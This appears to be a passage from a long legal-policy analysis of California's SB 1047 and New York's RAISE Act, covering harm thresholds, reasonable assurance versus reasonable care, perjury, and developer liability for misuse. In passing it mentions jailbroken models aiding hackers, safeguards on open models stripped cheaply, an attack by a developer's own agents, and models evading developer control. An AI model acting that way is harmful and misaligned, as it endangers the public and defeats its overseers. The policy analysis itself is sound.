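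New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) replaced that definition with one close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the amendment passed and that enforcement will begin in January 2027. The law firm Wiley also notes the similarity in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

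The financial threshold is twice as high as in SB 1047, and the new wording covers only property, which makes it harder to count lost business. But the threshold now applies to weapons as well, so an attack that did more than $1 billion in damage to a port's property would qualify even if nobody was hurt. As in SB 1047, the figures describe a risk that developers must manage, and the state can enforce the law before a loss of that size occurs.

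Neither current law has a heading for harms of "comparable severity" or for instructions, two phrases disputed in 2024. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 still covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but both current laws cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Ball's jailbroken model, which explains an attack to a human hacker, would fall outside the cyberattack heading.

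New York's exclusion for public information is broader than SB 1047's in one way and narrower in another. It covers information available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form" and does not mention an ordinary person. But the other source cannot be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, whatever it cost to train. A developer therefore cannot argue, as it could have under SB 1047, that a cheaper chatbot would have given the same answer.

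The Hugging Face attack would fit the new headings more easily. A cyberattack no longer has to hit critical infrastructure, as the list in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reflects, and New York's text has a separate heading for a model that evades its developer's control. The harm would fall even further short of the threshold, which is $1 billion instead of $500 million. But both laws define a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and after July 2026 a developer would find it hard to call an attack by its own agents unforeseeable.

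## How sure "reasonable assurance" required a developer to be

Until August 2024, the phrase "reasonable assurance" set how confident a developer had to be of preventing critical harm. No draft required a guarantee, although critics read the phrase that way, and from 5 June the wording excluded that reading. A better objection was that nobody knew how to test a model well enough to reach even moderate confidence.

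### Where the phrase stood

The February bill used "reasonable assurance" only for the safety and security protocol. To claim the exemption from most duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That wording sounds close to requiring certainty, even with "reasonably" in it. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the 16 April draft, kept the same test.

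On 5 June Wiener changed the exemption test to "provide reasonable assurance". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* lists this among several changes he made in response to industry groups. The California Legislature's text of that date also added a one-line definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

The draft did not explain "practical certainty", which presumably means being sure enough to act as though no doubt remained. The definition set an upper limit on how sure a developer had to be but no lower limit, so a court could have required anything from fair confidence to just short of practical certainty.

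The Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption later in June. Under its proposed wording, which the California Legislature printed with the staff analysis, following the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The protocol also had to identify specific tests sufficient to provide that assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

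The developer needed confidence about the size of a risk. Suppose an engineer designs a footbridge and estimates that it has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in any year. Everyone may agree that this risk is acceptable, but she may still doubt her estimate because the steel supplier kept poor records. "Unreasonable risk" concerns whether a one-in-a-million chance is acceptable, and "reasonable assurance" concerns how far she can trust that figure. Even if she is satisfied on both points, the bridge could still collapse.

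The ban on release did not contain the phrase "reasonable assurance." A developer that followed a good protocol could still discover an unreasonable risk and not be allowed to release the model.

### What auditors mean by it

The drafts gave no source for "reasonable assurance", but the phrase is most familiar from auditing. International Standard on Auditing 200 describes it as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor reaches it by gathering enough evidence to make the risk of approving seriously misstated accounts acceptably low. American auditing standards use the phrase in the same sense.

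Textbooks often express that risk as a product:

risk of a wrong approval = chance that the accounts contain a serious error × chance that the audit misses it

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's accounts contain a serious error, and her checks would miss such an error one time in ten. The chance that the accounts contain a serious error she misses is then 2 percent. If she finds that too high, she can check more invoices. The auditing standard sets no figure for acceptable risk, and under it, a good audit can still miss a clever fraud. An error discovered later does not by itself show that she did her job badly.

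An auditor can take every care and still lack reasonable assurance. If a fire has destroyed most of a company's records, she may spend a month on the accounts without finding the evidence she needs. The auditing standard then forbids her to give the usual clean opinion.

### Guarantee, confidence and care

Critics of SB 1047 often confused three things a law might require: a guarantee that no harm will happen, good grounds for confidence that the risk is acceptable, and careful conduct, however much doubt remains. The table shows how they differ.

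| Requirement | Careful tests leave serious doubt | Tests support release, but a catastrophe follows |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of no harm | The developer cannot honestly give it | Broken |
| Confidence that the risk is acceptable | Not met | Met |
| Careful conduct | Met, if a careful developer would still go ahead | Met |

Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean confidence, which is also the most natural reading of the June wording, but a court would not have had to follow auditing practice. Whether the standard required confidence or careful conduct matters more than whether it required the guarantee that critics talked about.

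### The guarantee reading

In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Ball wrote in April 2024 that the bill's "basic mechanism" was to make developers guarantee that their models had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

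Ball wrote before the June definition, when the exemption still depended on excluding a possibility, so he had more excuse than later critics. But the requirement already included the word "reasonably", and a developer could do without the exemption. His comparison also shifted the question from what a machine can do to what its buyers will do. Jobs and Wozniak could not have promised that no customer would keep a drug gang's accounts on an Apple II, but they could have said with great confidence that the computer would not make a nerve gas attack significantly easier, which is much closer to what the bill required.

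Other critics kept using the word "guarantee" after June. Brookings described a common complaint that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their model would cause a catastrophe. Caltech researchers who opposed the bill wrote in a letter that this was "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed, but pointed out that the bill already contained the definition excluding full and practical certainty when the letter came out. That definition refutes the claim that the bill demanded proof.

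The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the same claim on 2 July, the day it passed the bill, according to Foley & Lardner. Laura Bennett, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, told members that the bill "makes certain developers guarantee that they can prevent certain harms", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). She compared a developer to an engine maker who has to certify that nobody will ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around the engine, and who is automatically liable if someone does. Nobody who spoke about SB 1047 at the hearing used the words "reasonable assurance", though the Chamber had used them in the written objection that the Legislature's staff quoted in June.

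Wiener replied that the bill did not require a guarantee and was not a strict liability law. He also addressed the comparison with engines, saying that car and aircraft makers must follow safety procedures when they design an engine, and that these procedures reduce the risk of an accident but do not eliminate it.

He was right about the guarantee, but his summary understated what the bill required. He told members that a developer had to evaluate its model and, if it found a huge risk, take "basic steps to try to reduce that risk". That describes only careful conduct. Under the committee's June wording, a developer that tried and failed to reduce a risk could not release the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Its protocol also had to provide assurance, which a sincere effort might not have done.

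Committee members showed little interest in the exact standard, and none asked how confident a developer had to be. The chair, Ash Kalra, observed that many companies had already committed to similar or stronger measures. Joe Patterson, a member who liked the idea of testing, was unsure how the state would enforce the rules if a model went wrong, and worried that the penalties might drive investment away. Nobody asked a technical question of Chris Painter, METR's policy director, whom Wiener had brought to answer questions about safety testing.

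### Tests that nobody had agreed on

At the same hearing, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised an objection that the June definition does not resolve. When a committee member asked whether the state should rely on companies' voluntary commitments, he replied that the bill would regulate hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests, according to the CalMatters transcript. He wanted the state to fund research into how models work, develop credible tests and publish them. Public pressure would then push companies to use the tests, and legislators could require them if it did not.

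Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that companies had already promised this testing to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. But those promises do not show that the tests are good. A company could run every test it knew of and still have little idea how far to trust a reassuring result.

The auditor's formula helps show why. She can estimate how often her checks miss an error because her profession has long experience of similar accounts. Suppose a team of biologists spends a month trying to get a new model to help design a more contagious virus, and fails. The model may be incapable of it, or a patient user may find the right approach in the second month or connect the model to a database the team never tried. The team cannot say how much its failure proves, because it has no estimate of how often such tests miss a real danger. Hiring more biologists would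 help, but nobody could say by how much.

Brookings, which defended the bill, accepted much of this. It called the capabilities of advanced language models "quite difficult to fully elicit" and said that industry practice was still developing. The bill added to the difficulty by requiring sufficient tests to be identified, because if none existed, no protocol could comply. The tests also had to cover modified versions of the model, and the protocol had to address the risk that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one.

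In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (May 2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil also wrote that nobody knew how to make these systems safe, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that the bill was too weak. The Attorney General would have to prove that a protocol had failed to provide reasonable assurance, which Weil thought would be extraordinarily difficult if nobody had come up with a better safety strategy at the time. He wanted developers to be strictly liable instead.

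Weil's prediction assumes that the court would judge the developer's conduct by comparing its protocol with the best available alternative. If the court had instead read "assurance" as confidence, the state would not have needed to show that a better alternative existed. It could have called an expert to testify that no existing test justified the developer's confidence, and that argument would have worked against every frontier developer. The lack of good tests could therefore have made the rule very hard to enforce under the first reading or very hard to obey under the second.

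The June wording offers some support for the milder reading. It required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, the standard explanations of the law that judges read to jurors. In drafting them, the division had to consider how rigorous a developer's protocol was relative to those of comparable developers, and whether the developer had measured the risks accurately, "insofar as reasonably possible given the state-of-the-art". Jurors who heard such instructions would probably have sided with a company that had used the best tests known. However, the Judicial Council, which issues California's standard instructions, could have rejected the draft, and the duty itself still required assurance.

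Courts had not settled what "reasonable assurance" meant for AI. Brookings acknowledged that the phrase was less established than "reasonable care", which has hundreds of years of precedent. Auditors have long experience with reasonable assurance, but they check accounts against detailed accounting rules, whereas an AI developer would have written its own protocol and chosen its own tests. The new state division could have published guidance later, but none was available to a company reading the bill in the summer of 2024.

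The objection is stronger as a complaint about vagueness than as a reason to require no confidence at all. Because the assurance concerned risk, a developer with imperfect tests could have gained confidence by keeping the model on its own servers, letting in a few vetted customers first and watching how they used it. A company that planned to let anyone download the model could not have relied on these precautions. If a company still had no good grounds to think that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, most supporters of the bill would have wanted it to stop. But a developer needed to know in advance how much evidence a court would accept, and the drafts gave little guidance.

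### Perjury

The drafts also required company officers to certify certain matters under penalty of perjury, which in California carries up to four years in custody. According to Brookings, the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed certificates, published findings and advised the Attorney General. It would have had no power to jail anyone, contrary to a more extreme claim that it could do so for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research.

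The California Legislature's 5 June text required a developer that claimed the exemption to certify its reasons. A developer without one had to certify its compliance with the bill every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The committee's version abolished the exemption and required a certificate of compliance within 30 days of a model's first release, as well as every year.

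According to the California Legislature's June analysis, the annual certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, explain how the officer had checked that the company was complying, and assess the risk that the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent those harms. That last requirement is hard to reconcile with the guarantee reading, since an officer who had guaranteed that the protocol would work could hardly also assess the risk that it would not. Bennett told the July hearing that developers had to certify "that a model will not lead to certain outcomes", but the analysis lists no such statement.

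Under the California rule that Brookings quoted, perjury also requires a person to wilfully state that something is true while knowing it to be false. Wiener made the same point in a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also opposed the bill: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." At the hearing he compared the certificate to a tax return, where a false statement is a crime only if the filer knows it is false.

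If a chief technology officer read a memo saying that the company had skipped half the tests in its protocol, then swore that the company had followed the protocol, that would be perjury, even if the model never hurt anyone. The officer would have committed no crime by swearing to this if the company had run all the tests and they had missed a danger, however bad the result.

A harder case is an officer who swears that the company complies while privately believing that its tests are worthless. Compliance included having a protocol that provided reasonable assurance, and a person can lie about a judgement as well as a fact. A prosecutor who had an email showing the officer's real belief might have brought a charge. But the standard's vagueness would have helped the defence, because the officer could say that he had thought the tests were good enough, and the prosecutor would have had to prove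 that he had not.

Critics were right that the bill created a criminal risk. According to the official summary at the head of the California Legislature's 5 June text, the bill would expand "the scope of the crime of perjury". Wiener's assurance that only the Attorney General could sue did not cover perjury, since county district attorneys prosecute most crimes in California. Brookings mentioned a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision, but noted that prosecutors seldom charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. An executive might still reasonably worry about an investigation.

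Legislators eventually replaced the penalty of perjury with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted the change would make much practical difference, because perjury convictions are rare.

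## What "reasonable care" changed in August 2024

In August 2024, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. Developers would have had to take the precautions that a reasonable developer would take, rather than have good grounds for confidence in their safety and security protocols. But the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and that ban did not mention care. Dean Ball feared that developers would effectively face strict liability. The bill's text does not bear this out, although the release ban is better evidence for it than the clauses he relied on.

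### What Anthropic asked for

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected to reasonable assurance mainly because the state could seek large penalties before anyone had been harmed, if a company's tests did not provide enough assurance. The company would also have to consider guidance that no agency had yet written.

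Anthropic warned that legislators and state agencies could be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It said its own leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

It proposed that each company write and publish its own protocol, with the state having no say over the contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would be "a factor" in deciding whether the company had exercised reasonable care.

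Anthropic described this as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". It accepted that a laptop maker should not be held responsible when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to stop him. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

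According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said that the amendments took the company's concerns into account. The amendments adopted the reasonable care standard and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had met that standard. They also abolished the Frontier Model Division and limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, but they had to record them before release.

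Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. The final text still listed what a protocol had to contain, allowed the Attorney General to sue over an inadequate one before anyone was hurt, and directed a state agency to write guidance.

Calvin, writing for the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the new standard by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every harm. Brookings suspected that the false claim about guarantees had also contributed to the change. Both explanations may be true, since the amendment could have fixed a real problem while also answering a mistaken complaint.

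### Where the new standard applied

The final text applied the reasonable care standard to the protocol, the tests, the safeguards before release and a general duty to take other appropriate measures. It also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace harmful actions back to the model that took them.

The change mattered most for testing. The June version, from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance", and such tests might not have existed. The August version required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. A company could meet that requirement by making good use of the tests available. The change was slight for safeguards, because the June version already required only "reasonable safeguards".

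Several duties did not depend on care. The bill required a developer to be able to shut its model down, to publish its protocol, to hire an auditor and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that reported an incident after 80 hours would have broken the rule however hard its staff had worked. Such deadlines are common in regulation and have little to do with who pays for a catastrophe.

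### The four factors

Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed that protocol;
3. whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
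4. how well and how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm from its model.

The bill made all four "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could not dismiss any of them as irrelevant, but it did not have to decide the case by them. A developer that fully followed the best protocol in the industry could still lose if it had ignored an obvious danger, while one with a thin protocol could win if its engineers had tested the model well and kept good records. The court could also consider factors that were not on the list, such as the price of a safeguard.

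The final text dropped the jury instructions planned in June and put similar considerations into the statute itself.

THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes the new standard as including "elements like adherence to NIST safety standards". None of the four factors mentions NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency), although a separate clause required developers to consider its guidance.

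The comparison with other developers could have hurt a company with a weak protocol if its rivals' protocols were strong, but helped it if theirs were also weak, because it could say that its own was comparable. A developer whose model was far ahead of the rest would have had nobody to compare itself with, and would also have been the most likely to meet a new danger first.

### One safeguard at two prices

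Imagine a model that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. A monitoring system would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. The expected loss would fall from $5 million a year to $1 million, so the system saves

(1% − 0.2%) × $500 million = $4 million a year

Leaving the system out looks careless if it costs $2 million a year, but not if it costs $6 million, because the company would then be spending more than the system saves. This example illustrates Learned Hand's formula as applied to a model, and is not California's legal test.

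If the same event also killed 1,000 people, the monitoring system would be well worth its $6 million cost. Federal agencies use values of around $10 million per death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the total loss would be $10.5 billion, and the system would save $84 million a year. Most of the bill's critical harms could involve mass casualties, so reasonable care could have required some very expensive precautions.

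Ball complained that the bill ignored trade-offs, such as when the developer of an open model could make it harder to misuse only by making it perform worse. None of the four factors mentions cost or lost performance, so he was right about the text. But lost performance is part of the burden of a precaution, and a developer could have raised it under the ordinary meaning of reasonable care. Mowshowitz argued more generally that reasonable care weighs burdens against benefits and does not require unreasonable effort.

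### The risk that remains

Once the company has installed the monitoring system, a 0.2 percent chance of disaster remains each year, for an expected loss of $1 million a year if nobody dies. Under reasonable care, the company must consider whether any further precaution is worth its cost. By this calculation alone, a second system that removed the remaining risk for $3 million a year would not be. The company would also have to consider whether the model was useful enough to justify running it at all.

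Reasonable assurance would not have required the company to eliminate the 0.2 percent risk either, because the June text required assurance only that the risk was not unreasonable. It would have been harder for the company to justify the 0.2 percent figure itself. Years of records on similar systems could have supported it, but if engineers had guessed it and the real figure could as easily have been 3 percent, the company would have lacked assurance.

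Under reasonable care, the same company could have argued that it had used the best methods available. That would not always have been enough, because someone who might be wrong by a factor of fifteen about a catastrophe would normally start small, watch closely or wait, and a jury could have expected a developer to do the same. But poor evidence alone would no longer have put the company in breach.

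The two standards therefore differed most where evidence was poor, as it was for the most advanced models. Two Democratic members of Congress from California, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity". They still opposed the bill, partly because the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind it were "significantly underdeveloped". That is a serious objection to reasonable assurance, which requires confidence, but it is weaker against reasonable care, because a developer cannot be careless for failing to use a test that does not exist. Developers would still have had trouble predicting which existing tests a court would expect them to use.

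All this assumes that "assurance" meant confidence. If a court had asked only whether a protocol matched the state of the art, as the planned jury instructions suggested, the new standard would have changed much less.

### The ban on releasing a risky model

Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. The provision did not mention care or what the developer knew.

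A careful developer that knew about the danger could not easily have violated the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard. Releasing a model with a serious risk that the company could not reduce would usually be careless, and Mowshowitz advised a developer in that position to stop until it had fixed the problem.

When a danger is hidden, it is harder to say whether a model posed an unreasonable risk on the day of its release. Suppose a company tests a model for six months with every method its experts know and finds nothing alarming. A week after release, users discover an odd sequence of questions that gets the model to design a dangerous virus.

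The state could have argued that there was an unreasonable risk, because the model had this ability whether or not anyone had noticed. The neighbouring clauses asked for "reasonable care" but the ban did not, and courts usually assume that legislators omit a phrase for a reason. The Assembly committee had deliberately made the ban stricter in June, and the final text required courts to interpret the whole act liberally to achieve its purposes. The four factors would not have applied directly, because they concerned only whether a developer had exercised reasonable care.

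The company's best answer is that "unreasonable risk" is itself a phrase from negligence law. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, defines negligence as conduct that falls below the legal standard for protecting others against "unreasonable risk of harm". Courts judge that risk by what a reasonable person could have known at the time, and it is hard to see how else they could. Someone who knew everything about the model and its users on the day of release would have known whether the attack was coming, and would have had no risk to estimate. If courts took that person's view, every catastrophe would have come from an unreasonable risk, so the word "unreasonable" would not rule out any of them.

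The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This definition doesn't help much, because it doesn't specify what the reasonable person is supposed to know.

The company's reading seems better when the state wants a penalty, since a penalty for a danger that nobody could have found would not make developers more careful. That reason does not apply to an injunction, because a judge can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model without blaming anyone, and by then the danger is known. On either reading, a company that kept selling access after users had published the trick would have been breaking the ban. A company that had let people download the model could have taken down its own copy, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

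A careful developer therefore had some reason to worry that a court would prefer the harsher reading of section 22603(c). Mowshowitz wrote that a developer whose protocol nominally met the requirements could violate the statute only by failing to take reasonable care or to follow its own procedures. The drafters probably intended this, but the wording did not guarantee it.

### Ball's fear of strict liability

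In his August post in Hyperdimensional, Ball feared that the result for frontier developers would be "in essence, strict liability". He argued, without relying on the release ban, that a good safety plan would not settle whether a developer was liable, because courts and juries could consider many other factors. He also expected the state's guidelines to become rules in practice, whatever their legal force.

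He was right that a plan would not settle the matter, but this is how negligence normally works. In 1932 Hand decided a case about tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Most other tugs had no radios either, but Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. California judges likewise tell jurors that they may consider the customs of a trade, but that following a custom does not excuse unreasonable conduct.

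Obeying government rules also usually counts in a defendant's favour, and sometimes it is enough to show reasonable care. In 1993 the California Supreme Court decided that an aspirin maker whose warnings were in English, as federal rules required, did not also have to print them in Spanish. But a company can follow every rule and still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more.

Ball had hoped for stronger protection. As he read Anthropic's proposal, safety plans would "determine or largely determine" liability, though he acknowledged that others read it differently. Anthropic's letter offers some support for both readings. Its outline suggested that a developer should share liability if a protocol below the industry's best practices had materially contributed to a catastrophe, but its detailed amendments asked only that the protocol's quality be a factor. The final text adopted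 the more modest request, but three of its four factors concerned the protocol, so Ball understated the plans' importance.

Ball's complaint about unpredictable courts was about "precise instructions", but it applies to reasonable care too. The best reason to share his concern is hindsight, which he did not mention. People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. After an attack that killed hundreds, jurors might pay more attention to the one test a company skipped than to the thousand it ran.

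The bill also required documents that lawyers could quote in court. Ball predicted that the yearly assessment of whether a protocol might be insufficient would count against developers of open models, who would in effect have to admit that their models were less secure. That seems likely. But the same documents could help a careful company by showing what it knew before release and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable, so that it would not have to rely on memory to persuade a jury.

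Hindsight affects other negligence cases too, and defendants still win many of them. American doctors, for example, win most malpractice trials. But courts largely let the medical profession's own practice set the standard of care, an advantage AI developers would have lacked. Ball wanted safety plans to serve a similar function for developers.

The text partly supports Ball on guidance. Developers only had to "consider" it, which Mowshowitz called a weak standard. But he also thought that guidance would help determine what was reasonable, and the bill allowed the state to issue "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. A company that had read such guidance and ignored it would have had to justify that choice after an accident. The first guidance was not due until January 2027, a year after the state could begin to seek penalties for harm, so there might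 have been no official advice during that year.

If the guidance did become the standard, though, developers would be further from strict liability, because a company that followed it could expect to be in a good position if something went wrong. Ball's fear makes sense only if ignoring the guidance would count heavily against a company and following it would hardly help. Negligence law can work this way, which makes it demanding. But under strict liability, it would not matter whether the company had followed the guidance or how good its protocol was.

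People who wanted strict liability understood that the bill did not impose it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the bill's rules reasonable but argued that AI labs "also need to be held strictly liable" for harm. According to the article, a technology worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable if its developers pay for the damage.

Ball's claim is closest to the truth for powerful open models. According to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless, and the developer could do little to avoid that verdict except keep the model closed. But the state would still have to show that the release was careless, so a company with good reason to think its open model harmless would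 have a defence.

In the same post, Ball conceded that if models were becoming so dangerous that releasing them without extensive testing was irresponsible, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with foreseeable harms. He did not think there was enough evidence that this was happening.

### Other verdicts on the amendments

Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing", according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. He had a point about the standard of care, because the ban on risky releases stayed and "reasonable assurance" had never meant a guarantee. But the phrase is unfair to the amendments as a whole, which also dropped a proposed regulator, the threat of perjury charges and most penalties for violations that hurt nobody.

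Dane Grace, who works for the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked SC Media who would evaluate reasonable care, and whether it would be a government board. The Board of Frontier Models would have approved guidance, but a court would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, general law would have determined whether a judge or a jury made that decision.

In Brookings' view, the change probably meant less rigour in safety and more certainty in the law. A company could now comply without being able to show that its tests deserved much confidence. The gain in legal certainty was smaller than centuries of precedent might suggest. Lawyers know that cost and common practice count when they argue about reasonable care, but no court had decided how many weeks a company should spend testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

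Anthropic was more positive about the new standard. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It welcomed the bill for clarifying that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and for tying their liability to the quality of their protocols, which it expected would encourage companies to write protocols that worked.

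Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so a rule that compared protocols would favour it over rivals that had none. The clarification was incomplete, because the bill made the quality of a company's protocols count but did not specify how good they had to be.

The same letter raised a problem with the bill's audits that most commentators missed. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty to take reasonable care. The state could issue binding rules for these audits, although developers did not have to accept the auditors' recommendations. Anthropic thought this would probably not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred, but it found the wording ambiguous. A cautious auditor might refuse to confirm that a company had taken reasonable care without strong evidence that its tests worked. Developers would then have had to meet something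 like the old "reasonable assurance" standard every year, as judged by an auditor instead of a court.

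## Harm done by other people using a developer's model

Most of the catastrophes that SB 1047's supporters feared would require a human attacker, and critics thought that only the attacker should be held responsible. The final text required developers to guard against such attacks only where their model would materially contribute to the harm, and the standard was mostly reasonable care. California courts already hold some companies responsible for what other people do, but they stop well short of holding a company responsible for everything its product makes possible.

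### The computer-maker comparison

In his August post in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagined a bill like SB 1047 in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh. The bill would have made manufacturers legally responsible for "any major harm accomplished using a computer". Ball thought everyone, including Scott Wiener, knew that computing would be worse today if such a law had passed.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, made the same point with a real crime. In 2000 a 15-year-old who called himself MafiaBoy knocked Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and other sites offline, some of them for days. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion. The think tank argued that prosecuting Microsoft because he used a personal computer would have been absurd, and that if a hacker fine-tunes Meta's open model Llama 3 to write malicious code, the fault is likewise the hacker's.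 *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes Ball comparing such liability to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

Ford does not owe a bank anything when a robber escapes in one of its cars, even if the car's speed helped him a great deal. Ford has not been careless, because it could not make a car that robbers could not use and that still suited everybody else. Ball's imaginary computer law would not allow that defence because, unlike the August text of SB 1047, it imposes strict liability. A 1984 law that required Apple to take reasonable care against mass casualties might have created tedious paperwork, but it would have required few changes to the Macintosh.

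AI developers can also do more than computer makers could. As Anthropic argued, they can train a model to refuse, and they can close a customer's account. But the think tank noted that many abilities are both useful and dangerous. The same vision ability that helps a blind person navigate a room could help a killer drone choose a target. No developer can remove one use and keep the other, which would count in the developer's favour under a standard that weighs burdens against benefits.

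The claim that the hacker is to blame also assumes that only one party can be at fault. If a landlord ignores a broken front door for months and an intruder attacks a tenant, a jury can find both the landlord and the intruder at fault and divide the responsibility between them.

The California Chamber of Commerce went further than Ball. In February 2025, after the veto, CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* claimed that developers would have been responsible for "any potential harm caused by a model built off their original model", regardless of what other people had done to the model. For example, someone might train it on nuclear or biological weapons data that the developer had never used. The Chamber also repeated its comparison with an engine maker.

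### What "materially enable" covered

The June draft covered harms that a model "enabled", a word that can describe almost any contribution, even supplying the electricity used in a cyberattack. In August the drafters changed this to "materially enabled". They did not define the phrase, but lawyers generally call a contribution material when it is significant enough to matter.

Calvin, speaking for the sponsors, explained the change with the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and access to the developer's model did not help him, ordinary tort law would not treat the developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. Calvin said the amendment made clear that the bill was not meant to override this rule.

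Two exclusions in the California Legislature's final text support him. One excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to what the other software could do. For example, a chatbot's developer would not be liable for a break-in at a power station if the hacker's program could do it alone and the chatbot only wrote up the results in better English. The other excluded any harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. The word "storage" suggests that a company could be answerable for an attack with a stolen model if it had guarded the model badly.

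The drafters missed a few places, including the clause on testing, which still referred to a risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. This probably made no difference, because the definition of critical harm already required that a model had caused or materially enabled the harm.

A material contribution to the harm, like the Mustang's to the robbery, would not have been enough to show a breach of most of the safety duties. The Attorney General would also have had to show that the developer took too little care or released a model posing an unreasonable risk.

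### When a fine-tuner took over

The Chamber's claim about "any" model built on the original is wrong for the largest modifications. Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model beyond the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million took on a developer's full duties itself.

Brookings describes this threshold as $10 million alone, but at first the number of operations would have mattered more. At a price where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the sum for a fine-tuner is

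$100 million × (3 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26) = $30 million

A company could therefore have spent $29 million modifying a model and left the original developer responsible for the result. Once the price of computing had fallen by two-thirds, a fine-tuner would have reached both thresholds at the same time. If the price had fallen further, the $10 million threshold would have been the binding one.

Anyone whose fine-tuning fell below the thresholds had no developer duties. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings attributed to a misreading of the definition of "developer". Calvin added that each person had to reach the threshold alone. If earlier users had already spent $9,999,900 on an open model, a student who spent another $500 would not have become its developer. He expected ordinary legal rules to cover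 companies that deliberately split up a large training run.

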